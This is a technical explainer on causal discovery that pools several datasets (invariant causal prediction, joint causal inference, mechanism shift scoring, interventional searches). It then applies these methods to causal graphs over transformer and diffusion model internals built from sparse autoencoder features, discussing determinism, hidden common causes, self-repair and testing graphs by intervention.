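A score can take this into account. X → Y fits both datasets with four parameters: two variances for X, and a slope and noise variance shared by both datasets. Y → X needs six parameters to fit equally well. With 1,000 rows in each dataset, X → Y therefore has the better BIC, by 2 ln 2000 = 15.2. IMaGES discards this information because it fits separate coefficients in every dataset, whichever way the arrow points. Standardising each dataset also discards it, because the slope is then 0.80 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second, in both directions.

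According to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), these methods assume that a variable's mechanism is the same in every dataset unless an intervention targeted that variable. An intervention can be an experiment or any other outside change, such as the change in the variance of X. The methods differ in which mechanisms they allow to change and in whether they require knowing which ones changed.

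### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a method for finding the direct causes of one chosen variable, the target. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that the target's mechanism is the same in all datasets, while the mechanisms of the other variables may change in any way. A regression of the target on all its direct causes should then have the same coefficients and residual distribution in every dataset.

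ICP tests this for every possible set of predictors. It keeps the sets for which it finds no significant difference between the datasets, and returns the variables common to all of them. Suppose the example also includes Z = Y + noise, an effect of Y whose mechanism doesn't change. With Y as the target, the empty set fails because the variance of Y changes, and Z alone fails because the regression of Y on Z changes. X alone passes, and X and Z together also pass because the mechanisms of Y and Z are both unchanged. The two sets that pass have only X in common, so ICP correctly returns X.

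If each test wrongly rejects the set of true causes at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable that ICP returns is a direct cause. A false cause can appear in the output only if the set of true causes fails its test, because otherwise the output lies within that set. This guarantee holds without assuming faithfulness. However, ICP often misses direct causes. If the datasets are identical, the empty set passes and ICP returns no causes. ICP is also slow, because each extra variable doubles the number of sets to test.

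Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings. ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below about 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. However, LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to find directions, had the highest rate of finding the complete set of causes in 54 settings, compared with 23 for ICP.

They also tested ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One dataset had 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. ICP searched for causes using two thirds of the strains at a time, and they checked its predictions on the remaining third. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. About 9% of gene pairs met this criterion. Six of the eight ICP predictions that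 could be checked were correct. Among the eight highest-ranked pairs from each of the other methods, at most two were correct, which is within the range of random guessing.

Eight predictions is a small sample, and the result depends on the settings. When Peters and colleagues relaxed the requirement for model fit, ICP made 21 predictions, of which 9 were correct. That is still far better than guessing, but a biologist would expect very different success rates from the two versions.

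The datasets don't have to come from experiments. Peters and colleagues split data on 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, and searched for causes of getting a degree. The split can use any variable that the target doesn't affect, and a degree can't affect where someone lived at school. Of 8,192 sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the test. Only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree, had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. The analysis also assumes that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree, which is debatable, since a nearby college may be cheaper to attend.

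One can't find a whole graph simply by running ICP on each variable in turn. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that this would assume no variable's mechanism ever changes, which would leave no differences between datasets to learn from.

### Adding the dataset as a variable

Stacking produces false edges because the dataset acts as an unrecorded common cause. Joint Causal Inference (JCI) records the dataset in the table. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) stack the rows, add one or more context variables that describe where each row came from, and run an existing search on the whole table. A context variable might give the laboratory, the drug administered or the patient's sex.

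The search can also use background knowledge about these variables. It is usually safe to assume that the measured variables don't affect the context. JCI also allows a stronger, optional assumption that no unrecorded variable affects both the context and the measured variables. Random assignment to datasets can justify this assumption.

In the example with two slopes, let C be the index of the dataset. C is related to both X and Y, but is independent of Y given X, so X is not a collider between C and Y. Because C affects X, the edge between X and Y must point to Y. The search finds this direction only if its test can detect a difference in variance. If the means are equal, C is uncorrelated with both X and Y, and a test based on correlation would miss C's relationship to them.

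The context variable provides information that no single dataset contains. In a drug trial, everyone in one group takes the drug and nobody in the other does, so neither group alone shows anything about the drug's effect. Tillman's method doesn't use this information because it tests each dataset separately.

Mooij and colleagues measured the benefit on simulated systems of four variables, some with hidden common causes, using 500 rows from each context. They ran the same search algorithm on different forms of the data. It found causal effects little better than chance when given only the first dataset, when given the stacked data without context variables, and when it combined p-values by Fisher's method. With context variables, nearly all the effects it scored with the highest confidence were real. Most of the improvement came from adding the context variables, even without background knowledge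 about them.

A method that assumed perfect interventions on known variables did even better when that assumption was true, but it did poorly on nearly every task when the interventions only shifted a variable's mean. JCI still worked in that case.

The name of a context variable can mislead. Mooij and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of plants gets sugar dissolved in water and the other gets nothing. If the context variable is called "sugar", the search result will appear to show that sugar makes plants grow, but the data support only the conclusion that something about the treatment does. Similarly, a variable called "laboratory" may stand for a difference in equipment, staff or time of day.

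The direction of a cause may also differ between datasets. For example, a car's engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill, but the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill. The graph for each situation has no cycles, but the joint graph has arrows in both directions, so JCI needs a search that allows cycles to handle such data.

Huang and colleagues' CD-NOD method also adds a variable that identifies the dataset. According to Perry and colleagues, its first stage runs PC on the stacked data, including this variable, to find the connections and direct some of them. The method allows hidden common causes that are constant within each dataset, because the dataset variable accounts for them.

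The second stage directs the remaining edges by measuring whether mechanisms change together across datasets. If X causes Y, changes in the distribution of X should be unrelated to changes in the effect of X on Y. If the edge is modeled in the wrong direction, each apparent mechanism mixes the two real ones, so the apparent mechanisms tend to change together. This method can work even if both real mechanisms change in every dataset, but it needs many datasets to detect a pattern in the changes.

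### Counting the mechanisms that change

Using a single variable for the dataset can hide useful differences. Suppose the second dataset differs from the first only in the distribution of X, and the third differs from the first only in the mechanism for Y. Both change across the three datasets, so the dataset variable has arrows to both X and Y, and the direction between X and Y is undetermined. Comparing only the first two datasets would determine the direction, because the mechanism for Y is the same in both.

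Perry and colleagues therefore compare datasets in pairs. Their Mechanism Shift Score for a graph G is

MSS(G) is the number of variables whose distribution given their parents in G differs between two datasets, summed over all pairs of datasets.

They first find the equivalence class and then choose the DAG in it with the lowest score. For the three datasets above, the counts are:

| Pair of datasets | Real change | X → Y | Y → X |
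|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | X | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | Y | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Both | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 6 |

A real change in a variable's mechanism also shows up when one conditions on the wrong parents, so the true graph never has a higher score than another DAG in the class, though it may tie with others. JCI can avoid the problem differently, by using several context variables, for instance one for each kind of change. In simulations by Mooij and colleagues, their most accurate algorithm did better with several context variables than with all of them merged into one.

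The assumption behind the score is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that datasets differ because only a few mechanisms have changed. The formal requirement is weaker: at least one mechanism must change, and at least one must stay the same. Suppose every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two datasets. With m datasets, where m is even, and an equivalence class of N DAGs, the theorem by Perry and colleagues then says that the true DAG has the lowest score on its own with probability at least

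1 − N(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(m/2).

For a single undirected edge, N is 2. A guarantee of 95% takes 26 datasets if ρ is 0.5, 80 if it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 742 if it is 0.99. These numbers are conservative, so fewer datasets may be enough in practice. If ρ is 1, no number of datasets is enough.

Simulations agreed with the theory. On graphs with six variables, Perry and colleagues changed half the mechanisms in each dataset and gave the methods the correct list of which distributions differed. With enough datasets, the pairwise score recovered the whole DAG, while PC with a single dataset variable recovered only the original equivalence class. When the methods had to detect changes from data with nonlinear effects, a test that assumed linear relationships did noticeably worse than more flexible tests.

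They also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. It identified a single DAG, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. Most of the arrows that didn't match either have directions that other studies also dispute or may belong to feedback loops. But the search started from the equivalence class of the accepted network, so it tested how well the score finds the directions of connections, not the connections themselves.

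### Searching data from known interventions

In a planned experiment, the researcher usually knows which variable the intervention targeted. A perfect intervention sets the variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, while an imperfect one changes its mechanism but leaves the causes connected. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with genes. Knocking a gene out removes the influence of the genes that regulate it, whereas knocking it down only weakens its activity.

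A perfect intervention on X distinguishes X → Y from Y → X. When the experimenter sets X at random, X and Y remain related if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. An intervention therefore reveals the direction of any edge between a variable it targets and one it doesn't. DAGs that are indistinguishable under the available interventions form an interventional equivalence class, which is usually smaller than the ordinary one.

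Greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES) adapts GES to data that include interventions. It assumes linear Gaussian mechanisms and perfect interventions on known targets, and searches through interventional equivalence classes, scoring them with BIC. Ejaz and Bareinboim note that, unlike GES, it isn't guaranteed to find the right class even with unlimited data, so a wrong edge isn't necessarily due to a small sample.

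Less Greedy Equivalence Search avoids this problem by handling the two kinds of data in turn. It first finds a CPDAG from the data without interventions. Then, for each undirected edge X — Y, it takes the datasets in which an intervention targeted X but not Y, and checks whether making X a parent of Y improves the score. If X and Y are clearly correlated in those datasets, the extra parent improves the score, and the edge becomes X → Y. If they are unrelated, it worsens the score, and the edge becomes Y → X. The algorithm also directs any other edges whose direction follows from this choice.

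Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that this procedure finds the correct interventional equivalence class in the large-sample limit, provided the CPDAG it starts from is correct. They compared it with GIES on simulated graphs with one intervention for every ten variables, using 10,000 rows without interventions and 1,000 rows for each intervention. The procedure was up to 10 times faster and about as accurate, so its stronger guarantee didn't produce visibly better graphs at this sample size. Its weakness is that it doesn't use the interventional data to find the connections. If the first stage joins the wrong variables, the second stage can only choose a direction for the false edge.

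Differentiable Causal Discovery with Interventions (DCDI), the method of Brouillard and colleagues, uses all the data at once and doesn't assume linear effects. It models each variable with a neural network whose inputs are the variable's parents. The model uses a separate network for each dataset in which an intervention targets the variable, and one shared network for all the other datasets. The score is the log-likelihood minus a penalty for each edge.

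Sharing mechanisms across datasets reveals the direction of causes. In the example with two slopes, suppose the search is given X as the target in the second dataset. Under X → Y, the shared mechanism of Y fits both datasets. Under Y → X, the model has to use one distribution for Y in both, although Y's variance is 1 in one and 2.92 in the other. With 1,000 rows in each dataset, a Gaussian model of Y → X would fit worse than one of X → Y by 274 on the BIC scale, and both would have the same edge penalty.

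DCDI doesn't add and remove edges one at a time. It gives every possible edge a probability and adjusts the probabilities gradually, together with the networks. To rule out cycles, it places the probabilities in a matrix A and requires

Tr(e^A) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables. The left side adds up all the routes that lead from a variable back to itself, with longer routes counting for less. It is zero only if there are none.

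Brouillard and colleagues proved that the graph with the best score belongs to the correct interventional equivalence class. The proof requires a dataset without interventions, sufficiently flexible networks, a small enough edge penalty and a version of faithfulness that covers interventions. They proved a similar result for an extension that also learns which variables the interventions targeted. Neither result guarantees that gradual adjustment will find the best-scoring graph.

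Datasets can also differ in both the environment they come from and the interventions made, for example if several laboratories each ran their own interventions. *Causal discovery from observational and interventional data across multiple environments* (Li, Jaber and Bareinboim, 2023) addresses this case.

### When many mechanisms change

All these methods assume that some mechanisms stay the same, or at least that mechanisms change independently. This is plausible for a carefully targeted experiment. For example, each yeast strain differs from ordinary yeast by one deleted gene, and Peters and colleagues left out any strain that lacked the target gene itself. People, hospitals and patient groups differ in many ways at once, and nothing ensures that most of their mechanisms are identical. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is a hypothesis about causal systems and is hard to verify.

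The assumption also conflicts with the reason for using a pooled score. If every coefficient differs between people, ρ is 1. The table shows what the methods return, given enough data, when every mechanism changes between every pair of datasets.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ICP | No causes |
| PC with one dataset variable | The ordinary equivalence class |
| CD-NOD, second stage | Possibly more arrows, if the changes are independent and there are many datasets |
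| Mechanism Shift Score | A tie between all DAGs in the equivalence class |
| Less Greedy Equivalence Search and DCDI, if every intervention targets all variables | The ordinary equivalence class |

These failures are safe because the methods return less information but no false arrows. If the target's mechanism changes in only a few datasets, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of predictors that is invariant in all but a chosen number of the datasets.

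With real data, the result also depends on which changes are large enough to detect. Suppose the slope in the second dataset of the example were 0.78 instead of 0.80. With 500 rows in each dataset, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so a test would usually miss the difference and the Mechanism Shift Score would correctly choose X → Y. With 100,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.002, so the test would detect the change, the two directions would tie, and the correct arrow would be lost. Perry and colleagues note that their method can therefore do better with imperfect tests than with perfect knowledge of the changes.

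Changes that are not independent are more dangerous because they can produce a false arrow. Suppose X causes Y, and from the first dataset to the second, the variance of X rises from 1 to 2.92, the effect of X on Y from 0.80 to 1.10, and the noise variance from 0.36 to 0.49. This is the original example with X and Y exchanged. The data are exactly what we would see if Y caused X and only the variance of Y had changed, so the Mechanism Shift Score would choose Y → X, no matter how many rows the datasets had.

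Three numbers would line up like this only by coincidence, but a difference in measurement can have the same effect. Suppose the mechanisms are identical in two datasets, but the second records X in units half as large, so every value doubles. The variance of X then rises from 1 to 4 and the slope of Y on X falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so X → Y appears to need two changes. Y → X needs only one, because the distribution of Y is the same in both datasets. The Mechanism Shift Score would again choose the wrong direction, and so would a search with a context variable. ICP would return no causes for either variable.

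Standardising each dataset would remove the difference in units, but also the difference in variance that revealed the direction in the original example. Whether to standardise depends on whether the scales are comparable. If they are, the raw values contain evidence about direction. If different scanners or laboratories recorded the datasets, a difference in variance may come from the equipment, and an arrow inferred from it is unreliable.

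## Causal graphs over the inside of one network

The searches described so far start from data because nobody knows the true graph. The developers of a trained neural network know every connection and its strength, but a search can still be useful. The connections link a huge number of quantities with no obvious meaning, while people usually want a graph of far fewer variables that they can understand, which the connections do not directly provide.

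### The wiring, the circuit and the summary graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens. The network's activations are the values these quantities take on a given input.

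A network's computation graph has a node for each activation and an arrow wherever the program uses one activation to compute another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat it as a causal graph in which the input represents outside circumstances, each activation is a fixed function of its parents, and overwriting an activation is an intervention. They point out that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are reversed here. Researchers know the model exactly, can read all its values at once and can run as many experiments as they like, but don't know what most of the variables mean.

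A circuit is the part of the computation graph that matters for one task. A standard example of such a task is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Finding a circuit means deciding which of the known connections matter for the task.

A summary graph replaces the activations with fewer, more meaningful variables. An arrow from "hunger" to "eating" in such a graph stands for many individual connections, and nobody can identify it just by looking at them. Finding a summary graph is therefore the closest match to ordinary causal discovery.

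The variables in recent summary graphs mostly come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it makes a poor variable. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

z = σ(W h + b), ĥ = D z + b′.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. For GPT-2 small, one widely used set of SAEs turns the 768 numbers in each layer's stream into 32,768 features. One feature in layer 12 has the value 1.35 at "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", and drops to zero if "him" or "he" replaces that word.

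Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an SAE gives one sparse description of the activations, and that others may fit equally well. A summary graph therefore depends on the SAE used to build it. Whether the same features recur in a network trained from another seed is a separate question.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built an early summary graph for image classifiers. They trained autoencoders at three or four layers, switched off each resulting concept with probability 0.1, and recorded how the later concepts and the output changed. In a pedestrian detector, a concept that followed a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output probability, compared with 0.0007 for a concept for feet. They fixed the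 graph's edges in advance, with every concept depending on all the concepts in the previous layer, and left learning a sparser structure to future work.

### Searching in the order of computation

CircuitLasso does search for the structure. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and predict each variable from those computed earlier. They use the lasso, as JointGES does in its second stage, and draw an arrow for each nonzero coefficient. If X is the table of activations and A the matrix of coefficients, the method minimises

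‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets how strongly the method favours a sparse graph. Every coefficient that would lead from a later layer to an earlier one stays fixed at zero. This rules out cycles, so the search reduces to ordinary regressions. It needs one run of the network per input and no interventions.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 16 synthetic tasks and indirect object identification from InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and a more accurate version, EAP-ig. EAP uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if the signal along an edge came from a different input. The last two columns of the table are derived from the results for the individual synthetic tasks, and the last row gives the score for a graph with no edges.

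| Method | SHD, all 17 tasks | Run time per task | SHD, 16 synthetic tasks | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 33% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 50% |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 43% |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s | 2.06 | not reported |
| No edges | | | 3.31 | 0% |

As Yin and colleagues claim, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and took a third of the time. But that accuracy is modest. The synthetic circuits have 3.3 edges on average, so an empty graph would have only one more error per task than CircuitLasso's output. On the two hardest tasks, all the methods did worse than an empty graph. The averages also imply that on indirect object identification, the most realistic task, plain EAP made about 12 errors, while CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16.

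The speed matters more for SAE features, because there are so many. Yin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence and predicted the features of each layer from those of the layer before. Some concepts persisted, such as a feature for words ending in "-self" that had a counterpart in every layer from 8 to 12. Others merged or narrowed from one layer to the next.

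They tested the graph by switching off its features inside GPT-2, and the effect was similar to that of an intervention-based method. But they tested individual edges only inside the fitted regression, where deleting a coefficient is bound to change the prediction. The regression's final target was also the linguists' judgement, not anything GPT-2 produced. On new sentences the regression was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a version with almost all its coefficients removed, so the last step of the graph explains little.

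A diffusion model offers a different kind of order because it generates an image in steps, starting from random noise and removing some at each step. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at steps 899 (almost pure noise), 500 and 100 (almost finished), which are numbered in descending order. Each SAE had 5,120 features, of which 10 could be active at once. For each of 10,000 image captions, they recorded a 1 for every feature that was among the most active and a 0 for the rest, then ran the PC algorithm on the resulting table.

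One of the graphs links a feature for a cat's whole face at step 899 to one for the centre of the face at step 500, and to others for the eyes and mouth at step 100. Kong and colleagues checked the features by changing them in the real model. Strengthening the whole-face feature altered the entire face, while strengthening the eye feature altered little besides the eyes. They also switched off the most active feature at each step while generating images from 10,000 captions. On a standard measure of perceptual difference, this changed the images by 0.220 when done at step 899, 0.020 at step 500 and 0.002 at step 100. On one set of prompts designed to produce nudity, suppressing a feature for nudity cut the rate at which a detector found it from 98.7% to 0.7%.

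These results are good evidence that the features control what they appear to represent and that early steps determine the broad layout, but they don't test any edge in the graph. A direct test would be to strengthen the whole-face feature at step 899 and check whether the feature for the centre of the face becomes more active at step 500.

The direction of the arrows is also open to interpretation. In Kong and colleagues' theory, parts cause wholes, because a face exists only if eyes and a mouth are in the right arrangement. The generator works in the opposite order, determining the face before the eyes. Overwriting activations can test only the generator's arrows, which run from whole to part.

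### Searching within one layer

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) searched for causal graphs without assuming an order among the variables. They took activations from layer 12 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained an SAE with 256 features, exactly 13 of which were active per question, and kept the 64 most frequently active features. They then fitted a linear model in which any feature could depend on any other, with penalties for edges and for cycles. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

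To evaluate a graph, they compared 20 features with many outgoing edges with 20 random ones. They set each feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. They divided the change for the chosen feature by the change for the random one, capped the ratio at 10, and averaged over the 20 pairs. Features chosen from the graph scored 5.65, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features, 2.48 for the most active features and 3.38 for those that varied most.

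The score's formula computes the changes inside the fitted linear model, without overwriting any activation in GPT-2. Setting a feature to zero in that model changes its neighbours by exactly the amount the fitted coefficients specify. The comparison therefore only restates which features have many strong edges in the graph, and is not strong evidence about causation in GPT-2.

The random features inflate the ratio further. Meherab and colleagues note that many of them have no outgoing edges, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap. If half the random features were like this, and the chosen features had only 1.3 times the effect of the rest, the score would be 5.65. They call the reported score a lower bound because of the cap, but they also suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing edges, which would be a fairer test. The random baseline is 1.032 on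 all three benchmarks, which would be a strange coincidence if it came from three different graphs.

The more basic problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. The network computes them in parallel from the layers below, and none of them is an input to another, so the correct causal graph over them has no edges. The dependences the search found must come from shared causes in earlier layers and from the SAE, in which one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive.

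### What determinism does to a search

A language model's activations lack the random noise that causal discovery usually assumes, because the same prompt always produces the same values. All the variation in the table comes from the choice of prompts.

The Gaussian score that GES uses breaks down when a unit is an exact function of its parents. Suppose a unit computes Y = 0.6A + 0.8B, where A and B are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With A as the only parent, the unexplained variance of Y is 0.64, and 1,000 rows improve the fit by 446. With both parents, the unexplained variance is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the likelihood has no maximum. On a computer, rounding might leave a variance of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the improvement would be around 32,000 and would depend on the precision of the arithmetic. A BIC penalty of 6.9 per edge is too small to keep the graph sparse when improvements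 are that large.

In practice the score rarely fails like this, because the table leaves most units out. If the table omits B, B acts as the noise in Y. Real units are also nonlinear, so a linear regression leaves an error even when it includes every input. Image generators are not always deterministic either, since the sampler that Kong and colleagues used adds fresh random noise between steps.

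Exact relationships also violate faithfulness. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so PC removes the edge between Y and Z. It also removes the edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. This leaves Z unconnected, although it depends on both. If Y is a rescaled copy of X, GES keeps one of the two edges but cannot determine which is right. The persistent "-self" features in GPT-2 small are close to this case, since each is nearly a copy of the one before.

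*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations as one of the standard ways to violate the form of faithfulness that PC and GES need. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes earlier approaches that handle these relations by removing variables determined by others, or by adding tests to detect them. But these approaches assume no hidden common causes, which is a poor assumption inside a network.

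### Hidden common causes in the residual stream

The omitted units that supply the noise usually feed many later units. Suppose B also contributes to a unit in the next layer, W = 0.6C + 0.8B, where C is unrelated to A and B. Neither Y nor W affects the other, but they have a correlation of 0.64 because both depend on B. If the table omits B, an edge between Y and W improves the fit by 527 with 1,000 rows. The search would add an arrow from Y to W, and more data would strengthen the case for it. Recording B would remove the false edge but bring back the exact relationship, so the analyst has to violate one assumption or the other.

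Shared causes of this kind are normal in a transformer. Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. The stream also carries whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which no feature represents. In the image generator, the caption is an obvious common cause because the model uses it at every step. A caption that mentions a cat can activate cat features at steps 899 and 500, whether or not the features at step 899 affect those at step 500.

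Yin and colleagues found a probable example in their own graph, a link between a feature for hunger or thirst in layer 11 and the "-self" feature in layer 12. They call it spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both concepts, such as the one about "himself" being hungry.

Predicting each layer from the whole previous layer is a partial remedy, because everything the network computes later depends on the residual stream after that earlier layer. If the features captured the stream perfectly at every token, earlier units could affect the next layer only through those features. The GPT-2 small graph comes closer to this than a graph over a few selected units, but its features are averaged over each sentence and leave out the part of the stream they fail to reconstruct.

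### Components that work against each other

Faithfulness also fails when effects cancel, and transformers contain components with opposing effects. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, after they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this self-repair the Hydra effect.

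They found a second kind of compensation in the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer. When the layer that promoted the answer was removed, these MLPs lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A toy model in the paper shows that these responses affect causal discovery differently. Let x be a copy of the input u, and let y = x + f. In what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, f = −x, so y is always zero. The two routes from x to y cancel, so ordinary data show no relationship between them, and faithfulness fails. In self-repair, f is zero while x is intact and equals u when x is disabled. Ordinary data then show a perfect correlation between x and y, and a search easily finds the edge. But an experiment that sets x to zero leaves y unchanged, which wrongly suggests that x has no effect on y.

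Erasure in real models is partial, so it weakens correlations more often than it removes them. If later layers offset 70% of an effect that would otherwise give a correlation of 0.3, the remaining correlation is 0.09. With 500 rows, adding the edge improves the fit by 4.1, which is less than the penalty of 6.2, so a search on data that omits the opposing component misses the edge.

Components may also oppose each other in undamaged networks more often than the name self-repair suggests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair reflects opposition that is already present before anyone removes a component. In indirect object identification, all seven of the attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that fitted its model were such counterweights. The paper also cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions against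 the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. If this is right, contributions routinely almost cancel on ordinary data, which threatens faithfulness more than a backup that acts only after damage.

Some self-repair has a simpler cause. A transformer rescales the stream to a standard size before producing logits, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by removing a head in the last attention layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate, and found that it made up for part of the head's lost effect. Rescaling does not fit naturally into a sparse graph because it connects every contribution to every other.

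### Directions from the layer order

Layer order helps determine the direction of causal edges, an advantage that the brain scans and patient records in earlier sections lack. A chain X — Y — Z that ordinary data leave undirected becomes X → Y → Z if X, Y and Z come from successive layers. The architecture fixes this order, so directing the edges requires neither non-Gaussian noise nor a second dataset.

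Knowing the order also protects against some cancellations. In the earlier example, where X directly lowers Z by 0.3 but raises it by the same amount through Y, GES would return the collider X → Y ← Z, with one edge missing and one reversed. If the order is known to be X, Y, Z, the arrow from Z to Y is impossible, and regressing Z on both X and Y gives the correct coefficient for X, −0.3. In general, once the order is known, a variable's parents are the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant. Cancelling effects don't change this set, although exact relationships between variables can make it ambiguous. CircuitLasso benefits from this because it considers all the earlier variables together.

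But the order of computation can't show that an edge is real. A dependence due to a shared cause becomes a false arrow from the earlier feature to the later one. The arrows also don't follow causes in the outside world. The GPT-2 small graph has a path from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger in layer 9, although people generally get hungry before they eat. The path is still reasonable as a description of the order in which the network computes these features.

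### The surrogate defence

Yin and colleagues accept most of these objections. They write that transformers have hidden common causes, dependent noise and nonlinearity, so they do not rely on the theorems of causal discovery. They use their linear model as a "surrogate" for the network, to show which components depend on which, and warn against reading its coefficients as causal effects. They argue that a real dependence almost always produces a nonzero coefficient, and that the lasso penalty removes weak dependences, whether real or caused by omitted units. The nonlinear version produced similar graphs, which suggests that nonlinearity is not the main source of error.

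This is a reasonable defence of the method as a fast way to find candidate edges. It is a less convincing reason to call the result conservative, as they do, because the penalty removes only the weak false edges. In the example with B omitted, any penalty that kept moderate true effects would also keep the correlation of 0.64.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that such a graph might support: that two things are associated, that changing one changes the other, and that a change would have altered the outcome in one particular case. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. If the activations in one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that layer contains information about the refusal but may play no part in causing it. All three graphs above rest on associations, so their arrows remain hypotheses until someone intervenes on the network.

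### Checking a graph by intervention

In a neural network, one can test an arrow from feature A to feature B directly:

1. Run the network on a prompt and record all the features.
2. Run it again, overwriting A when the network reaches its layer.
3. Hold every recorded feature between A and B at its value from the first run.
4. Measure the change in B, and repeat over many prompts.

The average change is the direct effect of A on B, relative to the chosen variables. Without the third step, the result is the total effect, which includes any effect that passes through other features. Pairs without an arrow also need testing, because the graph predicts no direct effect between them.

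The result depends on how one overwrites A. Setting A to zero may put the network in a state that no real prompt produces, and the later layers may behave abnormally. McGrath and colleagues reduced this risk by using values from 15 other prompts, though this made the results noisier. With SAE features, replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction would also delete whatever the SAE missed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the stream.

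Finding backup components requires removing several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a known set of heads, then looks for other heads that matter more once those are gone. To test whether general damage would have the same effect, it also removed other sets of three heads, using the 16 out of 5,000 random sets that came closest to the true set in how much they disrupted the network. These removals did not reveal the backups. Preventing the rescaling step from reacting to the removal made known backups easier to identify, so rescaling did not explain the backups.

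Interventions can give solid support to a graph built from correlations, without causal discovery. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) joined SAE features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, whenever their activity across the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then changed connected groups of features, such as one for China and one for capital cities, in the running model. Suppressing the China group and strengthening the Nigeria group made the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Such substitutions worked 96% of the time for facts about countries, but only 48% of the time for changing the form of a verb and 23% for changing the requested operation. These tests show that many of the groups control the model's answers, but not that each edge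 inside a group is real.

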